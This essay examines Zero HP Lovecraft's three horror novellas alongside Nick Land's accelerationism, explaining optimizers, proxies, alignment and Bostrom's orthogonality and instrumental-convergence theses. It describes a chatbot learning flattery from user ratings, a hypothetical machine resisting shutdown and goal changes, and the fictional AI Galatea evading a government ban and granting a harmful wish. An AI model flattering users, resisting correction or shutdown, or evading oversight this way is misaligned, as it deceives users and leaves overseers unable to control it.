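# Capital, egregores and AI in the fiction of Zero HP Lovecraft

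## Zero HP Lovecraft, his stories and the ideas behind them

Zero HP Lovecraft is the pseudonym of an American horror writer who began publishing online in 2018. His main works are three novellas, "The Gig Economy", "God-Shaped Hole" and "Don't Make Me Think", set in a near future with errand apps, augmented-reality lenses and brain implants. In each, a man discovers that the devices around him serve something inhuman.

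The pen name refers to H. P. Lovecraft (1890–1937), the American author who founded cosmic horror, in which people discover powers indifferent to human life and values. "HP" is also gamers' shorthand for hit points, the amount of damage a character can still take, and a character with zero dies. In *Dying for Love of Power*, a long review of the fiction in Athwart, the pseudonymous essayist Salvator R. Tarnmoor calls this a bad pun and reads it as a warning that civilization has almost no vital spirit left.

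Zero HP, as this report calls him to distinguish him from H. P. Lovecraft, posted "The Gig Economy" to a WordPress blog on 11 May 2018. davidyat.es' *The Gig Economy* (2018), a review written eleven days later, describes it as the only post there. The blog later moved to the newsletter service Substack, where he calls himself a "horrorist", according to Reletter's directory entry *Zero HP Lovecraft*. A hardcover collection called *They Had No Deepness of Earth* followed. Its title comes from the parable of the sower and describes seed that sprouts fast on stony ground and withers. He told the magazine Countere, in the interview *King of the Weird*, that the first release ran to only 200 copies. Buyers paid for an NFT (a unique token on a blockchain, the kind of shared ledger used by cryptocurrencies) and received a printed book in the post.

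His politics are public and well to the right. He told Countere that he avoids labels but is "sort of comfortable" with neoreactionary. Neoreaction was an anti-democratic online movement of the 2000s and 2010s, associated with the blogger Curtis Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land. He also called himself pro-market, which seems at odds with his first novella, in which money is the monster. Tarnmoor offers a plausible way to reconcile the two, describing Zero HP as a fatalist about markets. On this reading, he thinks markets hold more knowledge than any person and that nobody should interfere with them, a view that could also frighten someone who holds it.

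### The three novellas

"The Gig Economy" follows a freelancer who takes anonymous jobs from an app, such as moving an unmarked package or watching someone else move one. One job is a neurological experiment that gives him new senses. He learns that a not-quite-human entity commissioned the experiment. The entity's origin is hidden in an ancient book that nobody has scanned. The plot draws on Land's idea of capital as an intelligence with ends of its own.

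In "God-Shaped Hole", people see the world through lenses that change how it looks, and men sleep with robots that strangers control remotely through a service called Pygmalion. The narrator wants something human beneath the performance. He finds a cult, a virus that makes bodies grow extra limbs, and Galatea, a program its makers intended only to please men.

Sources disagree on when this second novella appeared. The Chadnet wiki's copy of *God-Shaped Hole* is dated 22 October 2018, while Athwart gives 2019. The later date is more likely. A reader commenting under the blog's copy had finished the story that morning and linked to a review dated 2 December 2019. The podcast Both/And (2019) also had Zero HP on to talk about "his new book" on 21 November 2019. The podcast's notes do not name the book, but no other novella fits.

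"Don't Make Me Think" (2021) takes its premise from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. A boy receives an implant at eleven, in a state where the devices read minds and partly steer them. As a young man, he breaks out by force and joins outlaws who make contraband pleasure programs. His rise to command and his fall follow Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Dead Man" step by step, as Tarnmoor points out. In that story, a gang lets a newcomer rise because its chief has already condemned him.

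### One plot, told three times

Tarnmoor reads all three as the same story. An intelligent, alienated young man lives in a world of personal digital devices. Out of curiosity, desire or rebelliousness, he tries to get past the devices to something real. He finds something so far beyond him that it drives him mad, and the reader is left with the record of how it happened.

The type is recognizable from the first lines of "The Gig Economy". Mere Orthodoxy's *The Gig Economy* (2018), a short post recommending the story, reproduces them. The narrator is unemployed and lives in his parents' basement. Online, he poses as someone who is only pretending, as a joke, to live that way.

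The best scene for the search is in "God-Shaped Hole". A man called Carl makes recordings that teach his followers to take off their lenses in public, which they call "waking up". He stands in a green field and switches off the cosmetic settings, and the grass turns brown and patchy. He then throws a rock, which bounces off what looks like empty air. A metal cube about ten stories high stands there, and the lenses hide it even with every setting off. The narrator is relieved to have found a more or less normal person who talks about such things. He watches Carl's next recordings to the end, and when he opens his eyes, Galatea is standing in front of him.

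That scene goes a little further than Tarnmoor's summary, because it suggests that the young man's search is how the inhuman power gets hold of him. Carl suspects that the strange videos Pygmalion pushes to its heavy users are a way of recruiting for the cult, and he reports that the only way into the cult's temple is through an immersive novel. The freelancer in "The Gig Economy" reaches his employer through a paid job and a passion for old books. The leader of the outlaws in "Don't Make Me Think" reasons that a black market could hardly survive total surveillance unless the authorities let it, and that someone must be profiting. In most dystopias the hero's first doubts are the start of a revolt, but in these stories they are more like a step toward being recruited.

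The pattern does not fit all three stories equally well. "Don't Make Me Think" closes with a minor character, Romero, asking himself whether he is to blame for the protagonist's end, which Tarnmoor considers relatively optimistic. The repetition also has drawbacks. davidyat.es complained that everyone in "The Gig Economy", including the fintech programmers, talks alike, and that the ending becomes incoherent. Tarnmoor defends the stories by arguing that mood matters more to a horror writer than plot and character, and that the three versions show one phenomenon from three sides, roughly money, sex and power.

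### Screenshots, links and emojis

Zero HP gives each novella a layout taken from digital life. Tarnmoor estimates that about half of "The Gig Economy" is straight narration and two fifths is text from documents that the protagonist comes across. The rest is screenshots of app pages and of posts from Twitter, Reddit, 4chan and Slack. Tarnmoor argues that because the protagonist's surroundings already consist of text, paraphrasing them would look like a poor substitute for pasting them in. The method also blurs where the fiction begins. davidyat.es says the piece looks like a rambling blog post until the reader searches for its subreddits and cryptocurrencies and finds that they do not exist. The same reviewer thought most of the embedded tweets were unnecessary.

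"God-Shaped Hole" relies on hyperlinks, which open short side pieces about the story's world and sometimes real articles. One reader commented on the blog that he had tried to tell the real from the invented and got it wrong several times. According to Tarnmoor, each new tab makes the reader hope for an explanation that will reconcile the shimmering images with the rotting bodies, but the explanation never comes. The reader ends up with a mild form of the narrator's own condition. Another commenter found the links a chore that halved the pleasure of reading. That tedium may be part of the effect, though aiming for it is risky.

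The same novella puts Greek letters in front of names and pronouns to show what kind of presence is behind them. A face in this world gives no clue to what is using it, so the reader learns to check the letter first. The narrator addresses his robot as "you" throughout, but the word has a beta when a remote partner is driving the body and a delta when he means the machine itself. Shadowy figures at the edge of one scene have an epsilon, as does Galatea when she appears.

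In "Don't Make Me Think," strings of emojis follow ordinary English words, such as a knife, a sheep and drops of blood after "sacrifice." Zero HP told Countere that he considers emojis a low form of expression, and compared his use of them to classical composers' use of folk melodies and bar songs. A reader can skip them, or stop to decipher them and lose track of the sentence. Tarnmoor writes that either way the text seems to impose itself, and one can only submit or struggle. The emojis stop in the last scene. Of the three experiments, this one is the most closely tied to its story's subject, a device that comes between a person and his thoughts.

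### Lovecraft's indifferent cosmos

H. P. Lovecraft wrote in a 1927 letter to the editor of *Weird Tales* that all his stories rest on the premise that common human laws, interests and emotions have "no validity or significance in the vast cosmos". *Yarvin, Houellebecq, Land, Fisher*, a 421.news essay on political readings of Lovecraft, quotes the passage at length, including his statement that a writer who wants to reach real strangeness must forget that good and evil, or love and hate, exist at all.

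H. P. Lovecraft's premise is that the universe is as indifferent to people as a flood is to the village it drowns, so pleading with it is useless. 421.news points out that a malevolent cosmos would put humanity back at the center, as its victim. Lovecraft did not keep to his own premise. His cosmos is sometimes indifferent and sometimes plainly hostile, and much of his horror comes from a eugenicist's dread of racial mixing, which is a local and human emotion.

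According to Tarnmoor, the difference between Lovecraft and Zero HP is how they treat reason. Lovecraft writes about its limits, and his horrors are things the mind cannot grasp, such as colors nobody recognizes and geometries nobody can calculate. In Zero HP's stories reason has no such limit, and people use it to build the thing that destroys them. "The Call of Cthulhu" opens with the thought that the most merciful thing in the world is the human mind's inability to correlate all its contents. As davidyat.es noticed, Zero HP rewrites this in "The Gig Economy" so that the most menacing thing is "the ability of the cloud to correlate its contents". Lovecraft's narrator is safe as long as nobody puts the pieces together, but in Zero HP's version data centers do this routinely.

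The contrast is a good one, but both writers have exceptions to it. Lovecraft had already imagined a technology that turns on its makers. The shoggoths of *At the Mountains of Madness* are shapeless creatures that an older race bred as slaves, and they rise up and consume their masters. According to 421.news, Land reads them as an allegory of capitalism and technology. Zero HP, for his part, also uses an ancient evil of the traditional sort. The power in "The Gig Economy" is connected to the god Mammon and the Tower of Babel, and Tarnmoor traces its babble back to Mesopotamian cuneiform. Even there, the evil travels through human inventions, from writing and coinage to the printing press and the internet.

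### Optimizers, proxies, alignment and egregores

The things people build in these stories tend to work. Galatea and Pygmalion very persistently do something close to what their makers asked for, and this causes the harm. Three terms from discussions of AI describe how this can happen, and a fourth, from occultism, covers powers that nobody built on purpose.

An *optimizer* is any process that steers the world towards high values of some measure, whether or not it is conscious. A navigation app is a small optimizer that compares routes and picks the fastest. Engineers wrote the app, but an optimizer doesn't need a designer. Natural selection produced eyes and wings merely because some animals left more offspring than others. Tarnmoor guesses that this is why Zero HP is drawn to evolution and markets. He thinks the author sees evolution as an algorithm that calculates the fittest species,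 and markets as one that calculates the most efficient price.

The measure is often a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Schools, for example, use exam results as a proxy for learning. Results track learning well enough until teachers' jobs depend on them. Teachers then drill past papers, and marks can rise without students learning more. The narrator of "God-Shaped Hole" explains Pygmalion in these terms. The algorithm maximizes engagement because engaged users keep using the service and pay for it, while a satisfied user might log off. So the service "promises sexual satisfaction but it profits from sexual frustration", even if nobody at the company means its customers any harm.

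*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want from it. For example, if a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly, the chatbot will learn to flatter, even though most people wanted a correct answer. The problem is that ratings are a poor proxy for what people want, so a more capable system would only be better at flattering. Zero HP did not write his novellas as forecasts about such systems. He told Countere that all the AI he had encountered was "terrible", and he expected that only a paradigm shift would give people real reason to worry about technology phasing humans out.

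An *egregore*, in occult writing, is a being created and sustained by a group's shared attention. More loosely, the word means a collective that seems to have aims of its own. A football rivalry, for example, fills stadiums and draws in children, though no living supporter started it, most would struggle to justify it, and none could end it. Neither Tarnmoor nor davidyat.es applies the word to Zero HP's fiction, but it suits what the narrator of "The Gig Economy" describes on the first page, in a passage that Mere Orthodoxy reproduces. He says that corporations are organisms that signal to one another through markets and use brands to take the places of friends in our "Dunbar rings", the limited circles of acquaintance that a human mind can keep track of.

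## Capital as an inhuman intelligence in "The Gig Economy"

Shortly after calling corporations organisms, the narrator of "The Gig Economy" passes on a rumor from the web that people "will discover or build" a god when they reach the bottom of the internet, which he pictures as an ocean. In the opening that Mere Orthodoxy reproduces, this god will end scarcity and turn people into commodities, "allowing us to be fungible with capital". Fungible things are interchangeable, like ten-dollar bills, so a person who is fungible with capital is worth whatever it would cost to do without him. The narrator adds "Amen", and it is hard to tell whether he is joking. The plot then shows how something like this could happen.

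### Errands with no visible purpose

Tarnmoor traces the errand app in "The Gig Economy" to TaskRabbit, a real service for hiring strangers to do odd jobs. On the app, even watching someone else move a package is an errand, and the person watching knows no more about its purpose than the courier does.

Splitting up work like this removes a safeguard people rarely notice, the workers' ability to refuse. Suppose a burglar needs one person to watch a house, another to copy a key and a third to leave a van around the corner. Most people would refuse to help with a burglary. If an app offered the three errands separately, at twenty dollars each, it would probably find takers, and none of them would knowingly have agreed to anything wrong. A worker who grew suspicious could do little to stop the burglary, because he would know only one step and the app could give that step to someone else.

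Secret projects have long kept workers from knowing what their work is for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium without knowing that it was for a bomb. The people in charge at Oak Ridge did know, whereas in the novella even the client is not quite human.

Markets also coordinate people who don't know the whole plan, mostly to everyone's benefit. No single person knows how to make a pencil, from felling the cedar to mixing the paint, and nobody needs to, because suppliers can judge from prices what is worth producing. Admirers of markets like to tell this as a cheerful story. Zero HP admires markets too, but his novella turns the story into horror by changing only the buyer, whose purposes no human shares.

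### New senses, an old book and a song

The job that leads to the client is an experiment in "sensory refactorization". Programmers refactor code when they reorganize it without changing what it does. The narrator gains what he calls virtual senses, built on top of his old ones, and things that used to look chaotic now seem obvious to him. In another passage, which davidyat.es quotes, he feels "as if all capital and data had become extensions of my body". The narrator cites the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier for the idea that the brain's map of the body can stretch to fit a virtual one. Tarnmoor interprets the new sense as an ability to detect profit, added to the natural five. If that is right, the job has made the freelancer useful in a new way, because he will look for profit himself instead of waiting for an app to offer him each errand.

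Meanwhile he has become obsessed with rare books. Part of the appeal is permanence, which he says "is the default" for physical objects, whereas making a record permanent on a blockchain is "high technology bordering on magic". Nobody can quietly edit a printed page, and the cloud can't reach a book that nobody has scanned. Yet the client's origin is hidden in such a book, which ought to be the safest place in his world. Tarnmoor argues that the book was never a refuge, because it was once the latest technology for turning experience into symbols, as the app is now.

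The mystery also involves an infectious song that fills its hearers with limitless greed and breaks down their speech into strings such as "The figularshis morror". The premise comes from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), in which an ancient Sumerian language can infect minds as a virus infects computers. Tarnmoor connects the greed and the babble because money is an abstraction from valuable things and language is an abstraction from what people see and feel. He compares the babble to legal language, which holds the economy together although hardly anyone except lawyers understands it. The comparison is apt, since most people have agreed to contracts they could not follow. In Genesis, the builders of the Tower of Babel stop work when they lose their common language, but users of an errand app need so little common language that their work could continue.

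Mammon, the New Testament's name for wealth as a master who competes with God, is behind the song. The blogger Scott Alexander had already used another old god, Moloch, as a name for destructive competition. The novella ends "The only way out is through!", and Tarnmoor finds nothing in the story to suggest that the process could be reversed.

davidyat.es called this the first horror story about the internet he had read whose author clearly understood the technology and drew the horror from it. He also disliked a jarring change of pace just past the middle, and what lost him at the end was a deranged monologue, which he likened to a giant rubber-band ball "of tangled implication". He had had the same trouble with some of H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and admitted that the fault might be his own. The complaint is a serious one, though, because a narrator whose mind is giving way is badly placed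 to explain what Mammon is or how it works. For an explanation, the best place to look is the work of Nick Land.

### Land's argument

Land is an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. He was the best-known member of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that, according to 421.news, combined unorthodox Marxism with occultism, cybernetics and cosmic horror. Of his essays, "Machinic Desire" (1993) and "Meltdown" (1994), both collected in *Fanged Noumena*, are closest to the novella. They contain an argument, though their prose is feverish and full of invented compound words.

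Land thinks capital works by positive feedback, like a microphone held near its own loudspeaker, where each sound comes back louder until the system howls. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback, turning the heating down when the room gets too warm. In his account, profit buys machines, the machines make goods cheaper to produce, and the savings bring more profit to spend on machines.

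This loop can also learn. Firms that judge costs and customers well grow while others shrink, so the market comes to hold knowledge that none of its members has. In "Machinic Desire", Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive system, meaning that the intelligence is part of how the system runs. He compares abolishing markets to curing a worker's false beliefs by removing his cortex. Because better calculation is profitable, firms pay for machines that calculate. "Meltdown" describes this as the stage at which markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". On this view, capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process at different times, which Matthew d'Ancona, writing in The New World, sums up in Land's phrase "capitalism is AI".

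People take part in this process without directing it, and Land writes that man is ultimately just a "problem, drag". He considers greed an obsolete psychological category because it treats an impersonal process as a private vice. He asks what could be more impersonal than a financier trying to double ten billion dollars, and it is hard to see what personal need the second ten billion would meet. "Machinic Desire" goes on to describe money spreading like a virus, "replicating itself through host organisms" and reprogramming what they desire. This nearly describes the song in "The Gig Economy". "Meltdown" comes just as close to the errand app when it describes industry breaking human effort into ever more intricate sequences, from pedals and levers to automated environments that capture a worker's smallest movements.

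Land borrows a theory about the origin of life to show how a helper can replace its host. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things to copy themselves were crystals in clay. Carbon molecules began as parts of that system, took over more and more of the copying, and finally copied themselves without the clay. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested that machines might replace biological life in the same way. Land adopts this suggestion and compares people to the clay.

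His most famous claim is that what people take for the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent ...", which has to build itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this means that effects come before their causes, and d'Ancona calls the idea near-mystical. A more modest version, which doesn't require anything to travel backward in time, is easier to defend. Investors fund what they expect to be profitable, so a widely believed forecast of a machine can attract the money and the engineers needed to build it.

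The modest version does not make the outcome inevitable, however, because many forecasts attract money and still fail. "Meltdown" itself forecasts a final breakdown, preceded by a series of thresholds in 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948 and so on up to 2011. Each gap is half as long as the one before, shrinking from 256 years to one. If the halving continued, the series would end in 2012, but no meltdown happened that year.

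*Hyperstition* is the CCRU's word for a fiction that helps make itself real. A false rumor that a bank is failing works this way if it leads enough depositors to withdraw their money. In *The Hegemony of Hyperstition*, Martel (2021) gives the example of the smartphone app, which was inconceivable for most of history, then became imaginable as science fiction, and is now part of daily life. Martel argues that people talk of ideas "smuggled" from the future because, once a technology exists, they look back and see it taking shape when it was only an idea. This sounds like ordinary hindsight. Martel also admits that hyperstition does not distinguish hoaxes from discoveries, and considers this both its power and its weakness.

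Land's essay "Teleoplexy" (2014) gives a drier account of capital as self-reinforcing intensification, and includes the formula "Acceleration is techonomic time". The commentary *Nick Land's Teleoplexia and Capital* traces the second half of "techonomic" to the Greek word for law and to Nomic, a game in which players change the rules as they play. The comparison helps to explain why Land thinks nobody can regulate capital from outside, since capital keeps changing the rules it operates under.

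### Accelerationism and its critics

Land's position is one form of *accelerationism*, the view that capitalism and technology form a single self-reinforcing process that is escaping human control. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land traces this view to Karl Marx, who supported free trade because he thought it would hasten revolution. Land goes further and sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it, because capitalism already destroys and replaces its own arrangements, and does so faster than a revolutionary could.

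Vincent Lê argues in *The No-Human Future* (2026) that the people who now call themselves accelerationists mostly misread Land's idea of acceleration. Some want to destroy the existing world and build a white ethnostate in its place, while others expect technology to bring something close to paradise. Both groups treat acceleration as a tool for a human purpose, but Land argues that it has no such purpose. An essay in Epoch Magazine says Land abandons three common assumptions, namely that causes precede effects, that people build institutions, and that the future is open to collective choice.

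*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article in a Vilnius University journal, finds that Land describes important tendencies of capitalism persuasively but runs into contradictions, which give good reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human subjectivity. His own virus metaphor supports the doubt, because a virus cannot reproduce without hosts. Capital also may not be a single thing. 421's *Nick Land* quotes him as saying that capital is essentially many capitals at war with one another. Competitors can produce a result that none of them intended without being a single mind with a plan.

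Another objection is that capital has not delivered what Land promised. Alex Williams wrote in e-flux's *Escape Velocities* (2013) that capital was producing slightly better gadgets amid political and cultural stagnation, and that anyone who wanted a radically new society would need politics as well. His remark about gadgets now looks wrong, but his point about politics still holds. Adina Glickstein, in Spike, thinks that Land's scenario has in a sense already arrived, in a duller form than he imagined, citing among other things the decline of human intellect and the lack of any labor protection. On that view, the most realistic part of "The Gig Economy" is the beginning, where a man with no employer runs errands for an app.

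### How close the novella is to Land

Zero HP knows this material. The narrator says that between jobs he reads Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, the French philosophers behind much of Land's vocabulary, then admits that he really plays shooting games with the PDF open on his other monitor. In a footnote, Tarnmoor links the babbling passage to Land's idea of a superintelligence that reaches back from the future to create itself through capitalism.

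"God-Shaped Hole" provides firmer evidence. Its first section is headed "Desire is a Machine", which recalls Land's "Machinic Desire", although Deleuze and Guattari had used almost the same words. A little later, a list of pornographic advertisements includes an artificial body part that reaches around "from the future to assemble itself", a joke that almost certainly comes from Land. It depends on readers knowing the original and finding it slightly ridiculous.

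Mammon comes out of an old book, which is compatible with Land's invader from the future, because "Meltdown" describes the future as arriving "even when camouflaged as a deposit of the past". The narrator's rumor of a god that people will "discover or build" also leaves open whether the god already exists or is yet to be made. The novella differs from Land in having a client, whereas feedback drives Land's capital without anyone placing an order. A horror story needs a monster for the hero to find, and the reader can then blame the monster for what the market does. This makes the plot easier to follow but weakens the story as an argument about markets.

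The two writers also take different sides. "Machinic Desire" calls for ever more uninhibited markets, and Land later moved to Shanghai, where, according to 421.news, he began "to worship Capital as an apocalyptic Great Old One". Zero HP tells much the same story from the point of view of a man whom the process uses up. In a passage that Tarnmoor quotes, he writes that people must find ways of "maintaining our humanity within a technological society", and that this partly means "embracing horror". Land has no wish to preserve humanity. Either writer could use "The only way out is through!" as a slogan, but in the novella a madman says it at the end of a monologue.

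### Whether capital will run out of people

In his interview with Countere, Zero HP raised a problem the novella leaves out. Building anything "from a moon rocket to artificial intelligence" takes intelligent people who cooperate, which he calls bio-capital. He believes advanced economies are using these people up, because those who build the technology have few children. His example is Singapore, and he sees the same happening to the American middle class. For him, the "accelerationist question" is whether enough human capital is left to reach the point where technology replaces people and sustains its own development.

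Land has made the same argument under the name "IQ Shredders". According to First Things' *A Primer on Neo-Reaction*, the argument is that big cities attract the cleverest and most ambitious young people and then reward them for putting careers before families. This is hard to reconcile with Land's earlier, more confident claim in "Meltdown": "Intelligent infections tend their hosts". By that standard, an economy that sterilizes its most useful hosts is not very intelligent.

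The argument assumes that the relevant abilities are largely inherited and that the gap in birth rates is wide and lasting. Both assumptions are disputable. In a comment under Isegoria's *IQ Shredders*, the writer Gwern agreed that the selection pressure is real but expected embryo selection and genetic engineering to become practical within a generation or two, before the selection did much damage.

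The speed at which machines improve also matters. Zero HP called AI "terrible" in an undated interview that treats his hardcover as new, which places the remark in late 2021 or soon after. By late 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. Birth rates take decades to change the supply of engineers, so if this pace continues, machines could replace engineers long before any shortage appears.

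## A machine built to please men in "God-Shaped Hole"

A single company, Pygmalion, built both of the powers in "God-Shaped Hole", unlike the market in "The Gig Economy", which nobody designed. The company made an artificial intelligence called Galatea to animate sex robots. After the government shut her down, strangers animated the robots remotely through a service also called Pygmalion.

The names come from the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his own ivory statue, which later writers called Galatea. The novella opens with his prayer in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*. He is too embarrassed to ask the gods for the statue, so he asks for a wife like it, but Venus understands what he means and brings the statue to life. Neither of the company's two products understands its users in this way. Pygmalion measures something other than what they want, and Galatea gives them what they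 ask for.

### Why Pygmalion profits from frustration

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pygmalion charges $10 a month. A satisfied user leaves after 2 months and pays $20 in total, while a frustrated one stays for 20 months and pays $200. The company tries two methods of matching people with partners, each on 1,000 new users. If the first satisfies everyone, it brings in $20,000, and if the second satisfies nobody, it brings in $200,000. A program that keeps whichever method earns more will choose the second, even without information about why people stayed.

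A user who got nothing at all might leave in the first month and pay only $10, so the most profitable version would keep users just short of satisfied. Recommendations give the company some reason to satisfy them, since a satisfied user who brought in nine others like himself would be worth as much as one frustrated user. A single $200 payment on joining would remove the incentive to frustrate users, because the company would earn the same however long they stayed.

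The narrator meets the same trick on a smaller scale in a dating assistant called Don Juan. It lets him rehearse a line on a simulated copy of Sophia, a woman he hopes to meet, and the copy rejects him again and again. Don Juan then offers a program to improve his voice and posture for $494 a month. He subscribes, repeats the line, and the copy smiles. The sellers controlled the only test he had of the program. He realizes that the copy was always going to reject him until he paid, and comments, "In a way it gave me confidence in the product."

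He explains human desire in similar terms. Evolution gave men a taste for certain signs of fertility, he says, and it all went wrong "the moment those signifiers stopped being a proxy for human fertility". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, had made much the same argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). Yudkowsky points out that evolution selects only for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves, including those in its relatives. Yet nobody had thought of this concept before the twentieth century, and the brain rewards sex whether or not it could produce a child. Contraception and the robots therefore both let men have the pleasure without reproducing.

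### What Galatea did

Galatea trained first by observing millions of encounters between people whom the company had linked through pairs of robots, and then by practicing against herself. The narrator suspects that the self-practice made her a monster. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by self-play in 2017 and became stronger than any human. But Go has rules that determine the winner, however strange the moves. Without such rules for pleasing a man, a program that practices alone could drift far from anything a man would want.

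Once released, she adapted to each customer. She was worshipful with the vain, for example, and obsequious with the insecure. Then her heavy users began to lose their minds, and the government banned her.

The fullest explanation comes from CarlTheClassifier, the man whose recordings teach people to take off their lenses. He has heard that Galatea was a weapon for driving people mad and that her release was a test, which he dismisses as drug-addled paranoia. Another rumor he has heard is that the company had the program outlawed because pirated copies were crowding out the original. He objects that this doesn't explain how anyone got rid of the pirated copies, or why the company did not keep its own copy running. He thinks it more likely that her makers accidentally made her far too capable, and that "AI psychosis" was a cover story for something worse.

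Carl says that clever programs are common, but Galatea differed in having "the thing underneath intelligence", a desire of her own. A smart machine can tell you what is the case, he says, but "it can never tell you what you ought to do". Her makers gave her a single aim, to fulfill the sexual desires of men, and Carl calls the result a kind of genie. Some men had terrible wishes, and he suspects that one of them used her to engineer a sexually transmitted virus that makes people grow extra limbs and organs, and that this was the origin of the cult.

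Carl is a poor witness. He admits that he has found no evidence of the cult by his usual methods, and much of what he says about it comes from an anonymous informant whom he advises his audience to take "with a grain of salt". Sophia also told the narrator to look Carl up, just after she had led the narrator to the cult's temple. She may have meant it as a warning, or it may have been the next step in recruiting him.

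A scene the narrator saw at the temple supports part of Carl's theory. Azathoth, a many-headed creature who used to be a man, tells the crowd how the virus came about. Galatea's rules forbade her to harm others but let her hurt a partner who desired it. For three years he refused her advances and begged her to help him do something monstrous, and she refused him too. Finally she gave him the virus he had dreamed of. Carl thinks a man used Galatea as a tool, but in this version she does the work herself, and Azathoth wonders whether he outsmarted her or whether she did "long to be outsmarted".

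The cult is also careful about consent. Before Azathoth devours Sophia, she declares to the crowd that she is "under no coercion or intoxication", apart from love. But the virus increases women's desire and suppresses their fear. If Sophia has it, she could sincerely mean her declaration without having freely consented.

The narrator is hardly more reliable than Carl. Soon after sleeping with Sophia, he sees Galatea in the street even though the battery in his lenses is dead. Infection or psychosis would explain this, and possibly much else in his story.

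### Two versions of Azathoth

H. P. Lovecraft's Azathoth is a mindless god at the center of the universe. Yudkowsky borrowed him for *An Alien God* (2007), an essay about natural selection. Living things look designed, he writes, but foxes seem designed to catch rabbits and rabbits to escape from foxes, as if the creator could not make up its mind. No mind designed them. Within each species, genes that leave more copies automatically become more common.

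This also explains why nature is so cruel. Certain wasps paralyze caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive. Numbing the prey as well would take the wasp very little effort, and a person could easily argue for this kindness, but "There's no one to argue with." Yudkowsky concludes that if evolution were a god, it would be Azathoth. He finds some comfort in this because he would like a creator he can outwit.

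The novella's Azathoth is almost the opposite of what Yudkowsky describes, since he has a mind and a political program. In his sermon, whose title parodies the Unabomber's manifesto, he complains that endless pornography has made sex trivial. He wants to make men so monstrous that sex will once again involve fear and shame. Tarnmoor notes that this Azathoth, unlike Lovecraft's, is openly libidinous. Pygmalion is closer to Yudkowsky's description, because it frustrates its users without ill will and they could not talk it into stopping.

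The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024), uses the term "deep atheism" for the attitude behind Yudkowsky's essay. A deep atheist gives up trusting God, as an ordinary atheist does, but also refuses to assume that nature, or intelligence by itself, will be kind. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this but thinks Yudkowsky goes too far. He argues that the mere possibility of danger does not justify constant vigilance, because vigilance has drawbacks and one has to ask how likely the danger is.

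### Does intelligence choose its own goals?

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives a more precise reason not to trust intelligence by itself. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A brilliant machine could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a beach. The thesis is only that such a machine is possible, and it doesn't address how likely anyone is to build one.

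Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means. A machine that counts sand has a reason to avoid being switched off and to resist changes to its goal, because either could stop it from counting. Galatea fits this thesis quite well, since she outlives the ban by running inside the bodies of the infected, where she goes on stirring up desires.

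Nick Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. In "Against Orthogonality", which the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land argues that drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He says nature has never produced a final value except by letting an instrumental one overgrow. Parents love their children for their own sake, for example, but this love evolved because it helped genes to spread. Land considers the drive towards greater intelligence the most important. A machine that put everything into improving itself would outcompete one held back by some other goal, so in the long run only the first kind would be left.

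In another essay, "Will-to-Think", Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. If Gandhi refuses, he is trusting something else over intelligence to tell him what to do, and Land thinks this position is self-defeating.

These arguments are weaker than they look. Parental love may have begun as a way to spread genes, but adoptive parents feel it too, and it is a final value for them whatever its origin. Land's history of values therefore supports Bostrom's view, because it shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want another. The argument from competition is better, but a machine that wanted to count sand could also see the use of becoming more intelligent before it started counting. And Gandhi could ask for a safer pill, or work out beforehand which changes to his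 values he would accept.

Pollack replies that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, and he chooses human ones. Land had dismissed human concerns as "monkey business", and Pollack answers, "I'm with the monkeys".

Carl's speech supports Bostrom, which is surprising in a novella that borrows so much from Land. Carl separates knowing from wanting and says that Galatea got her goal from her makers. Nothing in his account suggests that her goal changed as she became more intelligent. His remark about "is" and "ought" comes from the philosopher David Hume. Bostrom draws on a related idea of Hume's, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, although he says his thesis does not depend on it. Carl and Bostrom differ over what counts as a desire. Carl considers desire rare and primal, and Galatea one of the first machines to have it, whereas Bostrom needs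 only a goal that guides what the machine does.

### Why Galatea seems to enjoy it

Galatea is in one respect a good example of a badly specified goal. An instruction to fulfill men's sexual desires leaves open which men to satisfy and what to do if one man's desire would ruin life for everyone else, a problem that a single very persistent user exposed.

Galatea's behavior fits Bostrom's picture less well. She seduces people, and when she grants Azathoth's wish she looks "more wicked, and more beautiful than before", whereas a machine that counts sand would not gloat over it. Bostrom warns against imagining machines this way. He quotes Yudkowsky on the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where a bug-eyed alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. Yudkowsky's point is that the artist never asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. The temple scene resembles those covers,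 with its monster and its young woman in white.

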